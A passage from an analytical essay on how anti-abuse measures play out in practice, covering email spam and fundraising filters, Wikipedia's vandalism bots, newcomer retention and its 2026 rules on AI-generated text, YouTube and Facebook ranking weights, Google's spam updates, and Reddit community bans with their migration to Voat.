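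None of this proves that better email filters drove abusers elsewhere. In 2010, sales programmes could already draw customers from blogs, Twitter and search results as well as email, using the same shop and bank for all of them. This gave action against payments a major advantage over email filters, which protect only email, because closing a merchant account cuts the income from every channel at once.

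Cryptocurrency has weakened that advantage. It failed as a way to buy counterfeit software in 2012, but it suits extortion and investment fraud much better. A ransomware victim can't choose to deal with someone else who accepts cards, and the payment needs no merchant bank that a card network could threaten.

Identical spam never took much work to write, because one text served millions of recipients, but a convincing message to one particular person took research and time. Language models can now produce such messages in quantity, adjusting the tone, language and details to each target. In 2025 Sophos, another security company, judged that criminals were experimenting with these models but had not fully mastered them. AI has probably contributed to the move towards smaller mailings, though the Russian figures do not isolate its effect. AI also leaves filters with fewer identical copies to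 match. A fraudster still needs a domain or account with a decent reputation and a way to receive the money.

### Fundraising emails and other blocked mail

The 99.9% figure leaves out the legitimate mail that Gmail blocks. Alaa reports in *Gmail Inbox Placement Fell 9.4 Points in 2026, Validity Says* that the share of bulk mail reaching Gmail inboxes fell from 90.97% in the first quarter of 2026 to 81.57% in the third. The share that missed the inbox doubled, from about 9% to 18%. The data come from Validity, which sells services to bulk senders, and many recipients may not mind losing these newsletters. But if recipients wanted even a small part of that mail, Gmail is keeping a considerable amount of legitimate mail out of their inboxes.

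Political fundraising shows how hard it is to agree on what a spam filter should block. Republicans have complained for years that Gmail sends their appeals to spam more often than Democratic ones. A court and the Federal Election Commission both dismissed such complaints. In August 2025 the chairman of the FTC raised the issue again in a letter to Google, after press reports that Gmail was flagging messages with links to WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform.

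Two companies that monitor spam offered another explanation, telling Krebs on Security that messages from WinRed reached their spam traps far more often than those from ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. These hits suggest that senders had bought or harvested addresses, but don't show that every recipient was unwilling.

Many recipients of filtered fundraising emails might have donated. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports a study by Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell of two periods of heavy filtering in 2025. In the second, which affected Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, first-time donations through WinRed fell 75% below normal. That period ended in September, when Google stopped using a blacklist that the article describes as faulty. Ellis and Powell estimate that Republicans lost 142,126 first-time donations and $117 million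 over both periods. That is about $823 for each lost donation, so the total presumably includes later gifts from the same donors.

The study may well be right about the lost income, but that would not settle the dispute. Filters are supposed to reduce the income of people who send unwanted mail, but they also reduce the income of honest senders when they block mail by mistake. A loss of income could therefore mean either that the filters worked or that they blocked legitimate mail. Deciding between the two would require knowing how many of the blocked messages were addressed to people who had asked for them.

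Google responded with its own patch, which it had piloted from September 2022 to January 2023. Since September 8, 2026, American political committees have been able to register their domains in a Verified Sender Program. They must authenticate their mail and keep complaints below 0.3%, averaged over 14 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026) describes the programme as an easier way past the spam filter and quotes a Democratic strategist who predicted a flood of unwanted mail. Some Democrats also feared it would help "scam PACs", committees that spend little of what they raise on campaigns.

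Companies that help campaigns send email read the terms differently. Cocito (2026), in *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, explains that Gmail still filters the messages and does not guarantee that they reach the inbox. Mailgun's *Verified, not invited* adds that proving who sent a message does not make anyone want it. If these companies are right, campaigns that buy their address lists will probably keep having their email sent to spam and keep complaining about bias.

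## Wikipedia's rules and bots, 2001 to today

Wikipedia opened in January 2001. Almost anyone can change almost any article, and the change normally appears at once. The software keeps every version of every page, so editors can judge a change after it appears, whereas an email filter has to judge a message before the recipient sees it. If a visitor replaces the article on Canada with an insult, an editor can open the page's history and restore the previous version with one click. Wikipedians call this a revert, and it probably takes less time than typing the insult.

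Because edits are easy to revert, vandals work at least as hard as the people cleaning up after them and gain little for the effort. A mistaken revert is just as easy to undo, so editors can act fast without much risk to the article. However, they can't revert vandalism until someone notices it.

### Hoaxes, locks and patrols

In May 2005 an anonymous user created a short biography of John Seigenthaler, an American journalist who had once worked for Robert Kennedy. It falsely stated that people had suspected Seigenthaler of involvement in the assassinations of both Kennedy brothers. The claim was easy to remove, but it stayed up for about four months because nobody who knew it was false had looked at the page. The user later admitted to writing the biography as a joke on a colleague.

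Seigenthaler complained in *USA Today*, and in December 2005 Wikipedia stopped unregistered visitors from creating articles. This was a weak patch, since registration was free and visitors could still add the same lie to an existing article. In 2018 the English edition began to require an account at least four days old with ten edits to create articles. A change to the content rules addressed the problem more directly. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) recounts that editors must now remove contentious claims about living people that lack a good source immediately, without waiting for a discussion.

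Administrators, volunteers with extra powers, can also lock a page. A full lock keeps out honest editors along with vandals, so in late 2005 Wikipedia added "semi-protection", which excludes only unregistered visitors and very new accounts. Locks are suitable for a limited number of troublesome pages, but using them everywhere would end the open editing that built the encyclopedia.

On all the other pages, volunteers watched a list of recent changes, and software gradually took over some of the work. In 2006 a group of vandals inserted references to Squidward, a cartoon character, across the site. Tawker, an administrator, responded with a bot (a program that edits by itself) that searched new edits for simple text patterns and reverted the matches. ClueBot, which used handwritten rules, followed in 2007. ClueBot NG replaced it in 2010 and learned from examples, much as spam filters had begun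 to do some years earlier. By 2012 it was reverting more than 40,000 edits a month, with a median delay of five seconds.

ClueBot NG catches only blatant vandalism, partly because its operators chose to limit its mistakes. They tuned it to wrongly revert roughly one good edit in 1,000, and at that setting it misses more than half of all vandalism. Human patrollers handle much of the rest with other tools. Huggle shows them a queue of suspicious edits that they can approve or reject with one click. Twinkle adds buttons to Wikipedia's pages for reverting a user's edits and sending a prewritten warning.

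The harm vandalism does depends on how quickly it is removed. Suppose an article gets 1,000 views a day, or one every 86 seconds. Vandalism that lasts five seconds then has about a 6% chance of being seen, while about seven readers see vandalism that lasts ten minutes. The Verge's *This machine kills trolls* reported that readers would probably never see any of the vandalism, although it happened thousands of times a day.

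### What happened when the bot stopped

In the first half of 2011, ClueBot NG went down four times, for days to weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used these outages as a natural experiment. Reverts took almost twice as long while the bot was down. Editors reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made during the outages, but they eventually reverted the remaining bad edits.

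Several overlapping defences therefore contained the damage when the fastest one failed, though more readers saw vandalism and volunteers had more to do. An outage of a few days is better evidence than a comparison of Wikipedia before and after the bot's introduction, because much else changed over the years that such a comparison would cover.

However, the vandals probably did not know the bot was down. A permanent shutdown might have encouraged more of them and worn out the volunteers. The study also could count only damage that somebody eventually reverted, so its figures would miss an undiscovered hoax like the Seigenthaler biography.

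### Paid editors and their accounts

Someone who is paid to improve a client's article wants the changes to last, so the text has to look ordinary. Bots that search for insults and gibberish rarely catch it. Editors look for signs that one person is running several accounts, known as sock puppets. They can ask for an investigation, in which a few trusted volunteers compare the accounts' internet addresses and browser details. The software keeps these records for only about three months, and a careful operator can use a separate connection for each account, so investigators also compare the accounts' topics and writing habits.

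In August 2015 one such investigation led the English Wikipedia to block 381 accounts and delete 210 articles. Editors named the ring Orangemoody after one of its accounts. Its members looked for rejected drafts about small businesses and artists, then contacted the subjects, sometimes posing as established Wikipedia editors, and offered to publish the article for a fee. They also asked for monthly payments to protect it from deletion. The ring profited from strict reviewing, which made articles harder to get and produced the rejected drafts that the ring used to find customers.

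Blocking an account doesn't stop its operator from opening another. Nobody knows how many rings of fake accounts remain undiscovered, and those that are found can be large or long-lived. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, relay a *New York Times* report that people working for Jeffrey Epstein after his release from jail in 2009 used networks of fake accounts to change the article about him. (They doubt the newspaper's claim that the team also tried to hack administrators' accounts.) Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia Editors Want to Help You Catch AI Writing* describes more than 200 accounts that spread articles about an obscure composer, David Woodard, to 335 of Wikipedia's 343 language editions, more than have an article about the United States. Many of those editions have few patrollers. The promoter may have turned to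 them because other editions were better defended, or may simply have wanted an article in every language.

### Newcomers who did not stay

A revert may affect the person who made the edit in ways that are harder to undo than the revert itself. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia (those making at least five edits a month) peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined for years. Halfaker and colleagues investigated whether the defences against vandalism had contributed to the decline.

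They first had to rule out that newcomers had got worse. They drew 100 new accounts at random from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, and two researchers and three Wikipedians rated each newcomer's first editing session without knowing when it had taken place. The raters sorted newcomers into four groups: malicious vandals, people doing damage for fun, people who meant well but did not improve the article, and people who made valuable contributions. The last two groups are the good-faith newcomers.

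Their share of all newcomers fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 and then stayed roughly level. So vandals had become much more common, and patrollers had good reason to tighten up. But the decline in active editors began about a year later, when the mix of newcomers was no longer changing much. What changed was how well-meaning newcomers fared:

| Good-faith newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
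|---|---|---|
| Had a revert in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Edited again after at least two months | 25.6% | 11.7% |

These percentages come from only about 80 good-faith newcomers in each half-year, so 6.1% is five people and 18.2% is about 14. Chance could account for some of the gap, but the proportion who stayed had not recovered by the end of the data.

Halfaker and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much rejection mattered, controlling for the year and the newcomer's number of edits. Among good-faith newcomers, a revert in the first session was associated with 39% lower odds of staying, and a deletion with 55% lower odds. The odds were a further 88% lower when the patroller had used an automated tool, but this estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

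However, reverts alone cannot explain most of the drop. Even if, in both years, every newcomer whose edits were reverted had left, the rise in reverts from 6.1% to 18.2% would have cut the proportion who stayed from 25.6% to about 22%, but that proportion fell to 11.7%. Deleted articles, which this calculation leaves out, would explain some of the rest. Halfaker and colleagues claim only that the community's defences were to blame "at least in part".

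Impersonal treatment may also have driven people away, including some whose edits survived. By mid-2008, three quarters of new users received their first message from an automated tool. By Wikipedia custom, people who disagree with a revert should raise it on the article's discussion page, and the person who made the revert should answer. Editors who reverted newcomers by hand answered 67% of the time in 2005 and 56% in 2010. Users of Twinkle answered 53% of the time, but users of Huggle, which is built for speed, answered only 7% of the time. In 2,250 cases, a newcomer tried to start such a discussion after a revert by a bot, which could not reply.

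The tools also gave patrollers fewer options. An editor who comes across a useful fact in the wrong place can move or rewrite it, but a patroller working through a queue in Huggle can only accept or reject it. Halfaker and colleagues suspect that patrollers therefore reverted many edits they might otherwise have rewritten.

### Other explanations for the decline

Some researchers thought Wikipedia was running out of easy work. In 2009 Bongwon Suh and colleagues argued that editors come into conflict more often as fewer topics remain to write about. Newcomers typically edited articles four times as long in 2009 as in 2004, and additions to long articles were more likely to be rejected, whoever was patrolling. Halfaker and colleagues replied that only 0.362% of articles had earned the community's rating of "good". But that is a high standard, and a casual visitor can find nothing obvious to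 add to an article that falls short of it.

Later newcomers may also have been less committed, since people who joined an unknown project in 2003 were probably more enthusiastic than those who clicked "edit" on a famous website in 2008. The blind ratings show that the later arrivals meant equally well, but people with good intentions can still lose interest quickly.

In 2018 Nathan TeBlunthuis, Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill repeated the parts of the study that they could on hundreds of wikis hosted by Wikia, a company whose sites mostly cover games, television and other fan interests. They reproduced the results they could test. Newcomers whose work was rejected were less likely to stay, and the rules became more resistant to change as a wiki aged. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from something peculiar to Wikipedia. The findings also weaken the case against bots in particular,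 because few of these wikis had anything like ClueBot NG or Huggle, and rejection by hand still seems to have discouraged people.

These are still correlations, since nobody assigned the reverts at random. Newcomers who ignore advice might be more likely both to be reverted and to leave. The safest conclusion is that Wikipedia's defences harmed honest newcomers to an uncertain extent, and that counting vandalism alone would never have revealed this harm. A false positive on Wikipedia could lose a volunteer who might have spent years patrolling, rather than just a message, as in email.

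### Rules that became hard to change

Wikipedia's editors also write its rules. In 2005 they introduced a formal process for proposing new ones, and accepted 27 of 217 proposals that year, or 12%. In 2006 they accepted 24 of 348, or 7%. The number of proposals then fell every year, to 16 in 2011, while the acceptance rate stayed at about 7.5%. At that rate, 16 proposals a year would produce roughly one new rule.

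Some slowing was healthy, because a mature rulebook needs fewer additions. But Halfaker and colleagues also found that changes to existing rules became more likely to be reverted over time, and that newer editors' changes were especially likely to fail. Newer editors increasingly wrote "essays", advice pages that nobody has to follow. Editors created 69 essays in 2005, 164 in 2006 and at least 185 in every later year covered by the study. The editors most affected by the official rules had little influence over them, and bots and patrol tools kept enforcing those rules.

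### Text that takes longer to check than to write

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Wikipedia lost some of the advantage that had made vandalism easy to contain. A chatbot can write a plausible article with references in seconds. An editor can still revert it with one click, but may first have to open every source to look for the article's claims. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), which the nonprofit Wiki Education based on its work with university students who write for the encyclopedia, reports that the claims in such text are often missing from the cited sources.

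Editors formed WikiProject AI Cleanup in 2023 to find and repair AI-written text. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5% of some 3,000 English articles created in August 2024 contained a substantial amount of such text. Some of the writers were promoting a business or political cause, but others seem only to have wanted help with their prose.

The first strong patch made deletion faster. Editors normally discuss a proposed deletion for seven days, during which a false article stays online. In August 2025 they agreed that administrators could immediately delete articles that were obviously AI-generated and unchecked. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that quickly generated bogus content is a problem "if we don't have a way to delete it just as quickly". According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds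 to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, one ground for deletion is a phrase that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as "Here is your article about", since anyone who leaves that in has evidently not proofread the text. Another is plainly invented references.

A general rule took much longer. An early attempt, Wikipedia's failed proposal for a large language model policy, would have let people use AI text if they checked it by hand and disclosed which model had written it, but it never won enough support. On November 24, 2025, editors adopted a short guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), against using language models to create new articles "from scratch". The guideline did not cover existing articles, and a follow-up proposal to strengthen it failed.

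*Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away* (Bri, Soni and HaeB, 2025) reported a rise in blocks related to language models. In early March 2026, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). Ilyas Lebleu, who founded AI Cleanup, told Adair that an agent can run 24 hours a day and cause far more disruption than a person, even one using a language model.

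On March 20, 2026, the English Wikipedia accepted Lebleu's proposal to prohibit using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate articles from other language editions, under separate rules.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* gives the vote as 40 to 2, which is consistent with Adair's less specific description of overwhelming support among more than 40 editors. Wikipedians are supposed to weigh arguments rather than count votes, but it is still striking that about 40 people settled the matter for a site with tens of thousands of active editors. A month earlier, the German edition had voted 208 to 108 for a ban, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*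 (2026).

English Wikipedia's ban came more than three years after ChatGPT's release, which fits Halfaker and colleagues' account of rules that had become hard to change. Some of the delay was reasonable, because in 2023 many editors found AI useful and thought a ban too harsh, and a rule written then might have been based on guesses about the harm.

### Why style is not enough

A rule against AI text is difficult to enforce because editors cannot reliably tell from the text whether a person or a model wrote it. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models acknowledges that some people write like a language model, and requires evidence beyond style to punish anyone. It directs editors to check whether the text follows the content rules and to look at the person's other recent edits.

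The error rates show why this is needed. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing cites research in which experts in AI text recognised 90% of it and wrongly flagged 3.3% of human writing. People who seldom used language models did little better than chance. Suppose an expert reviews 1,000 new articles, of which 50 are AI-written, as in the Princeton estimate. The expert would correctly flag 45 of them but also flag 31 of the 950 human ones, so about four in ten accusations would be false, and an ordinary patroller would do worse.

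Such errors can hurt experienced contributors too. In the forum thread *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience says they were falsely accused of adding AI text to an article, and that formal complaints failed. This is one side of an unresolved dispute, but given the arithmetic, there will probably be others like it.

Style is also easy to change. The advice page is public, like SpamAssassin's rules, so anyone can use it to disguise AI text. Well-meaning editors can also disguise it by accident when they remove signs such as excessive boldface. The page warns against fixing only these signs, because the invented claims would remain and be harder to find.

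Some newer defences avoid judging style. Chatbots often attach hidden data to text that people copy from them. Since September 24, 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned English-language contributors when it detects this data in text they paste. The Wikimedia Foundation's engineering plan, *Introduce an LLM-specific version of Paste Check*, acknowledges that the tool will miss cases because AI companies keep changing the data. One volunteer who tested it found that pasting from a phone's clipboard did not trigger it. The warning may help people who don't know the rule, but anyone trying to evade it can retype the text or paste it through another program.

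Another 2026 measure, Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, applies once editors have established that someone has a history of using AI. Under certain conditions, they may then revert that person's similar edits without checking each one. If the person is the only significant author of an article, an administrator can delete it after five days without an objection. Anyone may restore the material, but must first check it against its sources and take responsibility for it. This shifts the work of checking from the editors who remove text to those who restore it, and brings the effort of removal closer to the effort of generation. Editors will also remove some accurate text, since nobody has to read it first, and volunteers may never check and restore some of it.

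### Results so far

Wikipedia was still receiving AI-written text in October 2026, when the advice page listed the most common signs of it in new material, including formatting code from chatbots and disclaimers about which sources were available. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang et al., 2026) estimates that language models have affected articles in certain categories by about 1%, but this estimate does not measure what the ban achieved.

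The most encouraging figures come from Wiki Education, which runs the edits of everyone in its programmes through a commercial AI detector, Pangram, and automatically emails those whose text is flagged. Staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the contributor to quote the source passage behind each claim. The text may return if the contributor can do this. The detector is therefore used only to select text for review, and the final decision depends on whether the sources support the claims, which matters more to readers than who wrote the sentences.

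In the student programme, the proportion of added text that Pangram flagged peaked in the spring 2025 term and has since dropped to just above 10%. The decline began in autumn 2025, when Wiki Education introduced its new guidance and warnings, so the March 2026 ban cannot have started it. Students, unlike anonymous promoters, also have a lecturer and usually a grade to think about. Some of the decline may not be real, because Wiki Education has no good way to tell how much AI text Pangram misses, and tools that disguise such text are improving.

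## Recommender systems and content moderation, 2012 to today

Wikipedia shows every reader of an article the same text. YouTube, Facebook and most other large platforms choose different material for each person, from far more than anyone could look through. The software that chooses is called a recommender system. It predicts how a user will react to each item, combines the predictions into a score, and puts the items with the highest scores at the top. In its simplest form,

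score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Each *p* is the predicted probability of one reaction, such as a like or a comment, and each *w* is the weight the operator gives that reaction. The table scores two imaginary posts in two ways. The probabilities are invented, but 1, 5 and 30 are weights Facebook used in 2018.

| | Holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (weight 1) | 20% | 5% |
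| Chance of an emoji reaction (weight 5) | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a substantial comment (weight 30) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score if only likes count | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Score with all three weights | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The photo wins easily if only likes count, but the insult wins with the other weights, even though users behave the same way in both cases. Publishers can respond without knowing the weights, by seeing which of their posts do well and making more like them.

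Recommender systems differ from the earlier cases because the operator is partly its own opponent. Unlike a spammer, someone who posts political insults may be breaking no rules, and is supplying what the ranking rewards. The operator also sells advertising around the posts that hold people's attention, so a patch that improves the results may cost it money.

### YouTube's changes of target

Until 2012 YouTube's recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on, so uploaders used misleading titles and preview images. Viewers left as soon as they saw what the video was. In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time instead. Cristos Goodrow, a senior YouTube engineer, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%, a loss the company accepted.

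An example shows why the change worked against misleading titles. Suppose 10% of the people who see a deceptive video's title click on it and watch for an average of 30 seconds, while 4% of those who see an honest video's title click and watch for an average of five minutes. The deceptive video gets more clicks, but it averages 3 seconds of watch time each time YouTube shows its title, compared with 12 seconds for the honest one.

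Watch time rewarded length, however, and many uploaders stretched their videos. They may also have done so because longer videos could earn more per viewer, since YouTube allowed advertisements in the middle of a video only if it lasted at least ten minutes (eight since 2020). Watch time also can't distinguish a viewer who is glad to have spent an hour on the site from one who regrets it.

For its next patch, YouTube began surveying some viewers, asking them to rate videos they had watched from one to five stars. It counts watch time as "valued" only if the viewer gives four or five. Because few people answer surveys, YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how other viewers would have rated the videos they watched. Uploaders will find this harder to game than a click count, since YouTube decides whom to survey. But a viewer who believes that the Earth is flat may give five stars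 to a video that promotes that belief.

In January 2019 YouTube therefore announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules or misinform people in harmful ways, such as by promoting fake miracle cures. It did not delete these videos, and people could still find them by searching or subscribing. *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former safety worker at Facebook's parent company, Meta, explains that such rules exist because platforms intervene more aggressively when they suggest something than when a user asks for it.

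YouTube said that by December 2019 Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos that it had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid checked the change independently by simulating the recommendations that followed videos from more than a thousand news and information channels, and using a classifier to spot conspiracy theories. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell sharply in the spring of 2019 but then partly recovered, for an overall fall of about 40% by early 2020. Both figures can be right, because YouTube measured viewing time and the researchers counted recommendations to a simulated user who was not logged in.

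The patch may also have cost YouTube little revenue. Goodrow reported that when YouTube demoted sensational tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that result holds more widely, good recommendations conflict with revenue less than they seem to, at least over periods long enough for annoyed viewers to leave.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook started by patching individual tricks. In 2014 it began to demote clickbait, headlines that withhold information so that people have to click. It measured how long people stayed away after clicking a link, assuming that those who came straight back had been disappointed. In 2016 it added a classifier that recognised typical clickbait phrases, trained on tens of thousands of headlines that its staff had sorted. In December 2017 it began to demote engagement bait too, posts that ask for a reaction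 directly, such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the target itself to favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family, over videos and articles that people consumed passively. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In late 2017 Facebook had already started showing fewer viral videos, which he said had reduced use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%.

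The new ranking gave a substantial comment 30 times the weight of a like. But people also write long comments when they are furious. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from the company. Facebook's researchers had found that publishers and political parties were reorienting their posts towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new ranking. The party was describing its own motives, but it had little to gain from inventing this explanation.

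Emoji reactions caused a similar problem. According to the *Washington Post*, Facebook began counting each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. Its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

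This patch was good but narrow. If every emoji reaction to the political insult in the table above is an angry one, setting the weight of angry reactions to zero lowers the post's score from 0.95 to 0.65. That is still higher than the holiday photo's 0.45, because most of the insult's score comes from comments. Facebook did stop rewarding posts for the further sharing it expected them to cause, but at first only for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo from April 2020, Zuckerberg did not want to extend this change to other subjects if it would materially reduce meaningful social interactions.

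Facebook disputed the conclusions newspapers drew from the documents. A spokesperson said partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before the site existed. Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to think that the company pushed angry content for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads next to it. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that this was why the company had an integrity team. That is a fair description of patching, but Facebook had created the incentive through its own choice of weights, and the people trying to contain the damage needed approval from executives who measured success by the same interactions.

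During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, randomly gave some consenting Facebook users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one for three months. These users spent less time on Facebook and saw about half as much uncivil content, but they saw more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. So by 2020 the ranking as a whole was promoting incivility but holding back untrustworthy sources, probably because of earlier patches. Facebook had temporary election measures in force for part of that period, so the comparison may make its ordinary ranking look better than it was.

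### Product reviews and Google's spam updates

Google's search results are another ranking that publishers try to climb, and Google has kept changing it since the Penguin update of 2012. In *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues examined what such updates achieve. They recorded the top 20 results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils", first in August 2022 and then roughly every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. To avoid personalised results, they reached Google through Startpage, a privacy service. Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking in that time.

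The researchers looked for affiliate links, which pay a website a commission when a reader follows them and buys something. These links are legitimate, but they give sites a reason to publish thin "reviews" of products that nobody has tested. About 29% of Google's results and 42% of Bing's contained them. For a basic search engine that only matches words, run on a collection of 200 million popular web pages, the share was 18%. Among all the English pages in that collection, it was 2.35%. A good search engine should produce some of this gap, because people searching for the best headphones want reviews. But pages nearer the top of the results also had more affiliate links on average and more repetitive text.

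Google's updates helped. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily linked pages dropped sharply after two updates in late summer 2022 and again after updates in February and April 2023, but crept back up between updates. Many spam sites vanished from the results within two weeks of an update, and most of those the researchers had identified were defunct by the end of the study, but new ones replaced them. Some of the new sites began as plausible review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists of Amazon products, so they had a respectable record by the time they started spamming.

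Bevendorff and colleagues found that affiliate spam in Google's results fell somewhat over the year, and that Bing's fell a great deal from a worse start, although news reports treated the study as proof that Google had got worse. The vocabulary on the pages became less varied at all three search engines, which may mean that the spam was giving way to bland text just good enough to pass. This pattern is close to convergence, with the level of spam rising and falling around a slowly improving average. One year is too short to be sure, and there was no version of Google without the updates to compare.

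The most common newcomers among the top sites were magazines. Established publications had found that a section of low-effort product reviews would rank well because of their reputation. In March 2024 Google introduced a rule against this practice, which it calls "site reputation abuse", along with rules against mass-produced pages and the reuse of expired domain names. In April it said that search results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, but it did not publish a method that outsiders could check.

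Some honest sites also seem to have suffered. HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, said in 2024 that it had lost 91% of its traffic from Google after a series of updates, while large publishers outranked it despite having done little testing. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the reputation rule unfairly demotes news publishers. A stricter rule would please HouseFresh but anger the publishers.

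Google is still patching its search engine against spam. *User First Intelligence* (2026), a study of search analytics, lists two spam updates, one from August 18 to 21, 2026 and another that began on September 24. Between them, in early September, an automated network of links began arriving. Penguin had targeted artificial links like these 14 years earlier.

### Where banned communities went

Bans are a better test of displacement than ranking changes, because they remove an identifiable group from a known place on a known date. In the summer of 2015, Reddit banned r/fatpeoplehate, which existed to mock overweight people and had over 150,000 subscribers, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with over 20,000.

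Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can't Stay Here*, followed 22,211 contributors to the first forum and 3,347 to the second. They matched each contributor on account age, karma and number of posts with a Reddit user who had not posted in the banned forum but had posted in others that its members liked.

| | Stopped posting on Reddit | Matched users who stopped |
|---|---|---|
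| r/fatpeoplehate | 21% | 10% |
| r/CoonTown | 19% | 16% |

To measure hate speech, the researchers listed words typical of each forum and kept only the clearly hateful ones, 18 from one list and 23 from the other. Before the bans, members used these words much more often than their matched users did. Afterwards, this gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown. With the longer, unfiltered lists, it shrank by 82% and 59%. Members who stayed on Reddit became more active in about 1,500 other subreddits, where hate speech did not rise significantly. They also opened replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but Reddit closed these or they died out within weeks.

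Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, object that this method mixes two effects, because the earlier counts included what people had written in the banned forums themselves. Suppose a member used 100 slurs a month in a forum that was later banned and 20 in the rest of Reddit. If the ban removes the 100 and the member cuts the 20 to 16, the total falls by 87%, but the member's use of slurs elsewhere falls by only 20%.

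Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem by leaving out the banned forums. They studied Reddit's largest ban, which closed about 2,000 subreddits at once in June 2020 without suspending their users. Reddit never published a complete list, so they identified the 112 forums with more than 100 daily users. Using over two billion comments, they compared about 189,000 people who had posted in those forums with other Reddit users before and after the ban.

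People from the banned forums used about 20% fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit. The reduction remained when the researchers compared comments within the same discussion, so it was not just a result of users moving to politer topics. The most active of them also wrote 10% more comments elsewhere on the site, so Reddit did not lose their attention. Other users did not become more hateful. A 20% reduction is much less impressive than one of 91%, but it is still the opposite of displacement, at least within Reddit.

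Some of the abuse did move to other sites. Voat, a copy of Reddit with few rules, had opened in 2014. Ahmed (2026), in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response*, counted posts and comments in the corresponding Voat communities for 90 days before and after each ban:

| Community | Date of ban | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FatPeopleHate | June 2015 | 180 | 46,750 |
| GreatAwakening | September 2018 | 3,727 | 36,051 |
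| CringeAnarchy | April 2019 | 369 | 2,048 |

Ahmed did not match individual users across the two sites, and activity around CringeAnarchy began to grow just before the ban. But the jump for FatPeopleHate is too large and well timed to be a coincidence.

Most of the abuse did not reappear on Voat, however. In Chandrasekharan and colleagues' data, r/fatpeoplehate received 1.2 million posts and comments between January 1 and its ban on June 10, or nearly 680,000 per 90 days. The Voat community's 46,750 is about 7% of that. Actual displacement could be higher, because some people may have gone to other sites and Voat's servers crashed under the influx.

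The newcomers also affected people on Voat who had never been part of these groups. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) found that toxicity in six general-interest forums, on subjects such as gaming and technology, doubled between the first ban and Voat's closure in December 2020. In most months, fewer than 5% of newcomers became central members, but they changed the forums through their numbers, usually making up 60% to 80% of active users. The researchers could identify newcomers only by when they arrived, so some had probably not come from a banned forum. The equivalent Reddit forums had 158 times as much activity, so a doubling on Voat adds little to the total amount of abuse online.

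Other communities built their own sites. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two of them. In November 2017 Reddit banned r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women and their own looks for their lack of relationships, and members moved to incels.co. In February 2020 Reddit stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and members moved to thedonald.win. The researchers collected over six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They left out the 15 days on either side of the move, fitted one straight line to daily activity before it and another to daily activity after it, and measured the gap between the lines.

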